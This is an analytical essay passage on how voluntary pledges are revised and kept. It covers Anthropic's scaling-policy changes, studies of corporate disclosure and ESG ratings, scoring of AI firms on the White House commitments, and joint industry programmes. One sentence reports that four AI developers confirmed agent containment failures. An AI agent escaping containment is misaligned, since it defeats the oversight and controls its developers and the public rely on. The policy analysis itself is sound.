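In a smaller revision, the same version narrowed the security standard for the third safety level just before that standard came into force. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the company's systems who sets out to steal a model. A narrow standard that a company meets may protect a model better than a broad one it ignores. But version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, only eight days before Anthropic released the first model it protected under that standard, so anyone relying on the broader wording had little time to notice the change.

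The pause pledge ended with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do. Anthropic promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its planned safety work, and regular Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers will examine. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

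According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Time, which saw the policy before publication, reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 (2026), it said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent. It argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping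 while its competitors carried on.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, welcomed the greater openness but worried about the loss of fixed thresholds. Under the old policy, a particular capability could trigger a halt. Without such triggers, he warned, danger could grow gradually, with no single point at which people would become alarmed.

The timing also invites suspicion. By Amodei's account, Anthropic began holding back Mythos, a much more capable model, in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pause pledge. That doesn't establish that the old policy would have required a pause, and holding Mythos back for months suggests that Anthropic didn't drop the pledge in order to move faster. In November it also postponed a training run. An outsider would have been wrong to infer from the dropped pledge that Anthropic would stop pausing in 2026, though both delays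 were now at the company's discretion.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safeguards already depended on what other developers did before version 3.0. Earlier versions contained exceptions, which grew wider with each major rewrite. OpenAI added its own exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Policy | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is developing AI so recklessly that global disaster is imminent | Loosen its restrictions as an emergency measure |
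| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and creates serious risk | Lower its required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic does not have a significant lead | Continue without a pause |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements |

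Under its clause, OpenAI would adjust only after confirming that the risks had really changed, saying publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can see the trigger, because a rival has to release something. But they may not be able to tell whether Anthropic's condition holds, because whether it has a significant lead depends partly on unreleased models.

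The argument for such clauses is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people build biological weapons, for example, a second developer that withholds a similar model loses sales and prevents little additional harm. This argument is strong when the two models are equally dangerous and equally available, but weaker if the second model is more capable, easier to use or open to a different kind of misuse.

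Another problem arises when several developers reason the same way. Suppose three developers are within a few months of each other, and each will pause only if it has a significant lead. None has one, so none pauses, even if all three would prefer a joint pause to a race. By Amodei's own account, the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic's condition for a pause will rarely hold. If the condition had a one in ten chance of holding when a dangerous model arrived, the new promise would bind in only a tenth of the cases the old one covered.

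The clauses in the table only allow a developer to do less under certain conditions. A conditional promise can work better if it rewards restraint. For example, a developer could promise to pause whenever its main rivals agree to do the same and let someone verify it. The developer would give up little if the rivals refused, and the promise would give each of them a reason to agree.

### Does ignorance excuse a revision?

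The best defence of Anthropic's changes is that its staff wrote the first policy in 2023, when researchers had few reliable tests for dangerous capabilities and no developer had run a safety framework before. A company that stuck to its first guesses would keep running tests that no longer measured anything useful. Anthropic had also committed in the original policy to updating it regularly.

But ignorance should make some of the first requirements too strict and others too lax. A company that sets each requirement at its best estimate can't predict which way it will later revise it, because if it expected to loosen the requirement, it would already have done so. A long series of changes in the same direction therefore suggests a cause besides learning, such as growing costs or promises that were too optimistic from the start.

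The climate data lean this way, with nearly three reductions in ambition for every increase, but they aren't conclusive because one surprise can push many companies in the same direction. High interest rates or the end of a subsidy, for example, would make emissions cuts more expensive for everyone at once. Even so, readers of a new target can expect the final version to be easier to meet than the first.

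Anthropic's record is mixed. It has added duties to report and to let outsiders review its reports, but it has removed the duty to stop. The new duties don't replace the old one, because even if the public learns from a Risk Report that a model is dangerous, someone still has to decide whether to release it.

What a company learned before revising a pledge matters, as well as whether it loosened or tightened the pledge. If Anthropic had found that its models were less dangerous than it feared, looser rules would have left the public as safe as before. But the reasons it gave were mostly that tests were unclear, governments were slow and competitors were moving quickly. If the danger might be real, unclear tests are a reason for more caution. Competition was already fierce in September 2023, and a pledge to pause was valuable because it would apply even when pausing would hurt the company.

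Anthropic can reply that it learned something about the pledge itself. It had hoped that other developers and governments would follow its example, so that it would not have to pause alone. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so part of that hope came true. The dispute is mainly about whether a pause by Anthropic alone would reduce the danger. If a less careful company would take its place, the old pledge no longer served its purpose. But Anthropic gave up something useful by dropping the pledge if a pause would slow the field or prompt governments to act.

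### Telling learning from retreat

A company that states in advance what would justify revising a pledge has less freedom to invent reasons later. Constellation Energy, an American power company, pledged to make its electricity entirely carbon-free by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". Readers can see that the target may change, but nearly any setback in policy or technology could justify changing it. The pledge would be more useful if the company named the subsidy or technology it needs and said what it would do without it.

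Anthropic partly passes this test. It disclosed in its 2024 exception that it might lower its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. But that exception applied only if a particular rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection and created serious risk. The case for version 3.0 was based on the general pace of competition.

Readers can see which way a pledge is changing only if old versions stay available. Anthropic keeps earlier editions of its policy on a public page, with "redlines" marking the changes in many of them. The page lists a redline for each of versions 3.1 to 3.3 but none for version 3.0, the largest change. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but a table would show the old and new promises clearly. By July 2026 the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the ninth edition in under three years and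 the fifth since February, so a reader who checked once a year would have missed several editions.

Climate pledges are often harder to trace. Shirley Lu, a researcher on the study of 2020 targets, told Columbia News Service (*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025) that her team's agreement with CDP prevented it from naming the companies whose targets had disappeared. CDP also said it had removed a search function that gave the public limited access to companies' answers. Tatlow recommends that companies keep earlier targets online, explain in plain language what changed and why, and give a revision as much prominence as the original announcement. Equal prominence would hurt a company that is backing away from its pledge far more than one with a good explanation, so it is a useful signal.

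The most demanding test is whether a company needs an outsider's consent to change its pledge, and few voluntary pledges meet it. A company that borrows money on condition that it keeps its debts below a limit can't raise the limit without the lender's agreement. By contrast, HSBC could move its own net-zero date by 20 years with an announcement on a web page. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. The trust is more independent than a manager would be, but it is part of the company's governance, and being consulted does not give it a veto.

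Developers are unlikely to voluntarily give outsiders a veto over their rules, and a veto could also block a sensible correction. A developer could instead publish any weaker rule several months before it takes effect. Evaluators with access to the developer's unreleased models could then report whether any of those models would have triggered the old rule.

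## What disclosure reveals and what it leaves out

Few outsiders see a company's unreleased AI models or read its emissions meters. Most judge a company by what it publishes about itself, and rating agencies and researchers turn those documents into scores. These scores are a useful guide to conduct only if companies that publish more also behave better.

### Two predictions about who reports

Economists who study voluntary disclosure expect better performers to report more. Suppose three chemical companies release 10, 50 and 90 tonnes of toxic waste a year, and investors know only that the average is 50. The cleanest company publishes its figure, because investors would otherwise assume 50. Investors can now work out that the other two average 70, so the middle company gains by publishing its 50. Only the dirtiest company has a reason to stay silent, but investors can then calculate its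 figure from the average and the other two.

This reasoning assumes that investors can check the figures and that a company can't offer them something else instead. The dirtiest company doesn't need to stay silent if it can impress some investors with ten pages about its commitment to clean rivers.

Legitimacy theory predicts the opposite. Companies with poor environmental records face more criticism from the public and regulators, so they write more about the environment than clean companies do, to defend their image.

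Companies seem to disclose more after a disaster draws attention to their industry, even if they did not cause it. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) reviews a study of the oil industry after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Other oil companies then wrote more about the environment in their annual reports. Increased reporting after an accident is therefore weak evidence that a company has a good record.

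### Why the studies disagree

The evidence is mixed in ordinary times. Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared what 131 US companies wrote about the environment in their 1990 annual reports with their 1988 toxic releases, which had become public in 1990. After he controlled for size and industry, the companies with worse records disclosed more. The link was stronger outside the most environmentally sensitive industries.

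In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) found the reverse, that companies with better environmental performance disclosed more. They studied 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries and looked only at information the companies had chosen to publish, in environmental reports and on websites. They scored it with an index they built from the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines, a widely used standard for sustainability reports.

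Both results could be right, because the two studies examined different documents and scored them differently. A clean company might publish figures for eight pollutants and two paragraphs of general text, while a dirty one publishes figures for two pollutants and ten paragraphs of general text. A researcher counting paragraphs would conclude that the dirty company discloses more, and one counting pollutants would conclude the opposite.

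Clarkson and colleagues' own results partly support this explanation, because they found signs that companies also used disclosure to defend their image. According to *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, Sustainability Reports' summary of the study, companies shamed into disclosing by bad press tended to give more "soft" information, which is hard to verify.

But the choice of measure may not explain everything. Cho and colleagues describe a 2007 study that applied Clarkson and colleagues' framework to 74 US companies and still found that poor performers disclosed more. Cho and colleagues also pooled 16 studies covering 2,672 companies and found an average correlation between disclosure and performance of about 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The results varied far more than chance would produce, but the variation was not explained by country, industry, or how researchers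 had measured disclosure or performance. With only 16 studies, though, the test could easily have missed a real influence.

An average near zero can also hide a relationship that isn't a straight line. Two further studies, one of 363 US companies and one of 533 Chinese companies, found that the best and the worst performers both disclosed more than those in between. If poor, middling and good performers score 60, 30 and 60 for disclosure, the correlation between performance and disclosure is zero. A reader can infer from a score of 60 that the company is probably not middling, but not whether it is good or poor, which is what the reader most wants to know.

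### Reported cuts and rising emissions

What a company leaves out can matter more than how much it reports. Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could voluntarily report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. A company could report reductions from individual projects even if its total emissions had gone up.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reported reductions with actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell among companies that did not take part. An earlier version of the study found that emissions rose at about 60% of participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*.

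A hypothetical power company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It makes two old plants more efficient, which saves 0.4 million tonnes, and opens a new gas plant.

| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| New gas plant | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total emissions | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Reduction reported to the registry | | 0.4 |

The company can truthfully report a reduction of 0.4 million tonnes, because the two old plants would have emitted that much more without the work. But a reader who takes this for the change in the company's total emissions will think they fell by 4%, when they rose by 5%. A competitor that cuts its total from 10.0 to 9.8 million tonnes but never joins the registry will appear to have done nothing.

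The power company could fairly respond that it had to serve more customers. If its output rose by 10%, its emissions per unit of electricity fell by about 4.5%. But the registry is still not a reliable guide to companies' conduct, because Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on how companies' carbon intensity changed.

They also found that participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and that pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to join. They suggest that these groups saw the programme as greenwash. If so, a company would have gained little from impressing regulators with a report that its critics were ready to attack.

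### Reporting the harmless items

A company can also mislead readers by choosing which pollutants to report. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied this at 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel measure it by taking the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company reports and subtracting the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators represent.

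In their example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it does, so its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A reader who counted the pollutants disclosed would think the company very open, although the five it left out cause almost half the harm. A steelmaker that reported only its greenhouse gases, by far its most harmful emissions, would look secretive on a simple count but have a score below zero.

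Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms of openness. According to the draft, the number of environmental groups in a country had no detectable effect by itself, but the most damaging companies were especially unlikely to disclose selectively in countries with many such groups. This makes sense if activists concentrate on the worst polluters.

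Scrutiny could also have pushed companies into saying nothing. A silent company scores zero on this measure, just like a completely open one, so silence could be mistaken for openness. Marquis and Toffel checked for this by leaving out the silent companies, and the results barely changed.

Trucost, the research firm that supplied the data, estimated much of each company's environmental damage from its revenue in different industries, so the estimates may reflect what a company makes more than how well it controls its pollution. Marquis and Toffel reduced this problem by controlling for sales and broad industry, but a steelmaker with unusually clean plants could still appear as a heavy polluter.

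The draft's averages are evidence that selective reporting is not universal. Companies listed only at home scored about −0.05, and those with a foreign listing scored about −0.11. On average, reports in both groups covered slightly more of the companies' damage than a count of their indicators would suggest.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors seldom read the reports of every company they own, so many rely on ESG ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which measure the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of about 0.99 between agencies.

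Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Scope.** Agencies rate different things. One may include a company's political lobbying and another leave it out. This accounted for 38% of the disagreement.
- **Measurement.** Agencies use different indicators for the same thing. One may judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. This accounted for 56%.
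- **Weight.** Agencies give the same things different importance in the final rating. This accounted for only 6%.

Suppose agencies A and B both give a manufacturer 60 out of 100 for its treatment of workers. Agency A scores the manufacturer's climate record by the quality of its published policy and gives it 90, for an average of 75. Agency B scores the climate record by actual emissions and gives it 30. B also gives the manufacturer 20 for lobbying, which A ignores, so B's average is about 37. Without lobbying, B's average would be 45. About 30 of the 38 points between the ratings therefore come from how the agencies score the climate record (measurement), and the other 8 come from B's inclusion of lobbying (scope).

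An investor who chose the manufacturer for its rating of 75 would mainly be rewarding it for a well-written policy. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010), a study of 15 chemical companies, found that those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic waste and comply less with environmental rules. Rating companies on their reporting and management can therefore rank the worse performers higher. The sample is very small, but it illustrates why a rater has to decide whether to grade those practices or the pollution itself.

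Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency scores a company highly in one category, it is more likely to score it highly in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. So when several scores from one agency agree, they may partly reflect the agency's general opinion of the company, and an investor shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

The ratings still have some value. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain useful information despite their noise, especially in how they relate to share returns. Averaging several agencies' ratings would also cancel out some of their individual errors, but not an error they share, such as one that comes from relying on the same misleading sustainability report.

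### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly scored 16 AI companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023. Fifteen of the companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues broke the promises down into 30 indicators, using the original wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

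OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% in the published article's detailed results but 54% in its abstract.

These scores count only public evidence, so a company that did the work privately got the same zero as a company that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They defend their approach by noting that the companies made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency. They also ignored leaks and press reports, so that each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

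A lack of disclosure matters most for the security of model weights. Companies could earn one point each for protecting the weights against hackers, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. No company earned all three, and 11 of the 16 got zero. The average score was 17%. (One passage in the article gives 22.9%, but the companies' scores add up to 8 of a possible 48 points.)

Some of these zeros are probably unfair. Several of the companies largely don't develop models, and any company may fear that describing its security will help thieves. But for each of the three practices, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. A developer can say that it has an insider threat programme without giving details that would help someone evade it.

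A company could also get a point too easily. The average score for watermarking (marking AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them) was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate images or sound and got most of these points automatically. For the promise to protect children, Meta got a point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them.

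The points also don't measure how well a company did something. OpenAI earned all three points for testing its models, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the promises, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. An anonymous insider told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

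Transformer also quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks developers' safety work, as saying that most companies were technically meeting most of their promises, but often weakly. One promise was to reward outsiders who found flaws, for instance through "bug bounties". According to Transformer, OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI both points for this promise a few months later. OpenAI may have widened the programme by then, or a limited programme may have been enough to earn both points.

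A company's answer to a journalist can sometimes reveal relevant work that its score leaves out. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for testing their models for all the risks listed in the promises, which include a model's ability to copy itself. Meta got a zero, which was correct on the wording of the promise. It told Transformer that it did not test specifically for self-copying, but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be an early sign of the same ability.

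The companies' publishing choices also fit the pattern of selective disclosure. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell them. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

### Who scored well, and why

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

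Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises suited the first group's business better. This would be a selection effect, like the one among companies with net-zero targets. Better documentation is another possible explanation, because the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out safety frameworks and its members are large companies with many people to write reports. Nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before they signed, so we can't tell from the results how much difference the promises made.

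A high score in 2024 also gave little assurance that a developer would keep its agents contained. None of the 30 indicators directly concerned containment, so the score could not have revealed this risk. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the four developers that confirmed containment failures in September 2026, had all been among the six highest scorers. This does not mean that high scorers are more dangerous, because these companies run some of the most capable agents, which gives them more opportunities to fail, and they admitted the failures.

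The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, is easier to interpret because it is designed to measure transparency. Each year it scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. If a developer publishes nothing about its training data, a zero for transparency is correct. But neither a zero nor a high score shows whether a developer chose its data well.

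A score can also leave out timing. Wang and colleagues collected documents up to a fixed date, so a company could earn a point for a safety report whether it came out with the model or months later. A late report is much less useful, because customers have to decide without it whether to rely on the model. Anyone using a yearly index to judge a developer should compare the developer's report dates with its model release dates.

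### What a score says about conduct

Large gaps between scores mean more than small ones. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, but the two researchers initially disagreed on an average of seven indicators per company, so the two companies' order could easily have been different. OpenAI beat Apple by 21 indicators, so it had clearly published far more evidence of keeping its promises.

Rankings can also depend on how much each indicator matters to the reader. Wang and colleagues weighted every indicator equally, and Google finished ahead of Microsoft, 77% to 73%. A reader who worries mainly about theft might make the three indicators on model weights count for half of the total score. Google earned one of those three points and Microsoft earned two, so Google's score would fall to about 57% and Microsoft's to about 70%. Differences in weighting explained little of the disagreement between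 ESG agencies, but here a reader with strong priorities would reverse the order.

A developer's silence about a safety practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when most developers that have it would disclose it. Suppose half of all developers have an insider threat programme. If only 30% of those would mention it, because the rest prefer secrecy, a silent developer still has a 41% chance of having one. If 90% would mention it, the chance falls to 9%. Silence about security measures is therefore weaker evidence of their absence than silence about practices that developers can safely disclose and usually do.

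A point is better evidence of conduct when someone outside the company can confirm what the company did to earn it. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a US government consortium on AI safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let a government institute examine their models directly. The institute would know whether they had honoured those agreements, but joining the consortium did not show that a company had shared anything.

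## Joint industry programmes and free-riding

Companies often make joint pledges because the public judges them as a group. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A company with a clean record suffered for its competitors' accidents and could do little about it alone.

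A joint programme may also forestall regulation. Nick Basta notes in the trade magazine Chemical Processing that some people think the chemical industry started its programme because it had to act quickly to prevent a flood of new rules. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people considered untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

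### Why members might not do the work

Suppose ten chemical companies agree to clean up their plants, which will cost each company $4 million. Each company's clean-up improves the industry's reputation by enough to earn all ten companies $1 million each, including any that did nothing. If all ten do the work, each gains $10 million, spends $4 million and ends up $6 million better off.

The table shows what one of these companies gains or loses.

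| | The other nine do the work | None of the others does |
|---|---|---|
| It does the work | $6 million gain | $3 million loss |
| It skips the work | $9 million gain | No change |

Whatever the others do, the company is $3 million better off if it skips the work, because it saves $4 million and gives up only the $1 million that its own clean-up would have brought it. The other nine face the same choice, so all ten may try to free-ride, sharing the reputation without doing the work, which would leave no reputation to share.

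A penalty of more than $3 million would make the work worthwhile. If the association catches only half the companies that skip it, the penalty has to be more than $6 million.

A very large company may do the work even if there is no penalty for not doing it. If it accounts for half the industry, its clean-up might be worth $5 million to it, which is more than the cost. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company with this much at stake. An outsider who sees the largest member working hard therefore can't assume that the smaller ones are doing the same.

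The weakest performers have the most to gain from joining. Suppose customers who knew every company's record would give each clean company $8 million of extra business and each dirty one $2 million. If they see only a membership badge, and half the members are clean, they will treat every member as average and give it $5 million. Each dirty company then gains $3 million from the badge, and each clean one loses the same amount. If clean companies leave as a result, the badge becomes less valuable to the remaining members. Membership can also protect a company after an accident, because the company can argue that it was following accepted practice.

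Some scholars think a programme can work without penalties. Executives whose companies lag behind may be embarrassed in front of their peers at meetings. Members may come to see pollution as their responsibility, and they can teach each other techniques that cut waste and save money.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that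 persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using the toxic releases that the plants had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

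Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than similar companies and operated in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits the theory that weak performers gain most from joining, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

In the study's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. Another analysis compared each company only with its own earlier record, to remove fixed differences between companies, and the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' improvement than to believe that it slowed it.

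The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefits, because the comparison counts the non-members' progress against the programme.

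*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to account for selection more directly. Companies that join may find it unusually hard to cut pollution, or may already be planning to cut it. The researchers therefore looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more attractive for the whole company, but the pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If many plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the programme is probably the cause. The method fails if the New Jersey engineers pass on what they learn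 to their colleagues in Louisiana.

The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to more than three years of that decline.

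The size of the increase is uncertain. The draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no significant average effect, with a 95% interval from 2% less pollution to 12% more. Neither version is evidence that the programme substantially reduced pollution.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

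The larger estimate is valid only if pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents solely by leading companies to join. That may not be true, because replacing old equipment to satisfy a regulator could also make a plant safer.

Companies have more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion stops production, injures staff and puts the company's name in the news, whereas people harmed by routine emissions may never find out which plant was responsible. In the example of the ten companies, preventing accidents might be worth more to each company than it costs. Members would then only need to learn how to do it, and a joint programme can help with that even if it never punishes anyone.

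### Outside audits and expulsion

The chemical association later strengthened its rules. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered King and Lenox's criticisms by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association also required independent auditors to certify members' management systems, with all members' audits due by the end of 2007.

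The preliminary draft *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) tested whether certification reduced emissions. It compared members with other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data from 1995 to 2010. Emissions fell in both groups, but certification made no statistically significant difference.

There are at least two possible reasons. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were below a fixed level. The programme also had less to add by 2002, because government rules then covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

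The evidence on ISO 14001, the standard on which the association modelled its certification, is more encouraging, despite the symbolic use that Montgomery and colleagues describe. Several early studies found that certified companies cut waste and resource use more than others, but Vidovic and colleagues warn of problems with the studies' methods and samples. They consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the two most systematic comparisons over time. Both found that certified facilities cut emissions more than uncertified ones. These researchers think outside audits may keep members to their commitments even if nobody publishes the findings.

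The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Facilities choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so those that can pass easily are more likely to apply. The chemical association required audits of every member, including those that had joined for the reputational benefit. Audits may be better at identifying committed companies than at changing reluctant ones, unless companies that fail lose something valuable.

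In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that heavy polluters were less likely to join if the association had shown it would expel members. A credible threat of expulsion can therefore make membership more informative about how much a company pollutes, even if it doesn't change any member's behaviour.

American nuclear power companies faced a stronger threat because their joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants and could turn to the government's nuclear regulator if a company resisted. According to King and Lenox, the institute shared its assessments with the regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the industry was small and regulation limited competition, so a company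 that spent more on safety had less to fear from its rivals. Trade associations in other industries may be unable to copy this, partly because competition law restricts how far they can punish members.

### Banks that pledged together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Its members pledged to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Most of a bank's emissions come from lending to companies that burn or sell fossil fuels, so it could keep this pledge by changing whom it lends to or by persuading its borrowers to cut emissions.

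Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared lending in Europe by banks with and without climate commitments. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were the most likely to commit. Making a commitment improved a bank's ESG rating. But committed banks did not cut their lending to the industries they had targeted any more than other banks did, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets of their own.

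The study covers the early years of commitments that run to 2050, so it can't show whether the banks would have acted later, and the alliance did not last long enough for anyone to find out. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, while Republican politicians were attacking joint climate action by financial companies. The remaining members loosened the rules in spring 2025, and the alliance closed that October.

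Members had joined when investors and governments rewarded climate pledges, and they lost little by leaving once membership became a political liability. The alliance could not use the threat of expulsion to keep members that already wanted to leave.

Banks continued to retreat from their climate commitments after the closure. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) describes a London School of Economics assessment of 36 of the world's largest banks. Their ambition had fallen overall in the previous three years, and some had cancelled targets and policies. In 2026, none had set a new target for 2030. Thirty called climate change a key risk, but only seven disclosed the assumptions they used to measure it in their accounts.

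### The Business Roundtable's statement of purpose

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, released a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 executives who signed it committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement set no targets, and the association had no procedure for checking whether companies followed it.

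Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signatories' companies broke environmental and labour rules more often, and spent more on lobbying, than other companies in the same industries. As with Responsible Care, companies with weaker records seem to have been more willing to sign.

This comparison is limited because large companies run more sites and may attract more inspections, so they have more chances to be caught breaking a rule. Much of the record also predates the statement, so it is better evidence of what kind of company signed than of whether signing changed anything. A defender could add that the statement described what the signatories were aiming for, and that a company with a poor record has the most room to improve.

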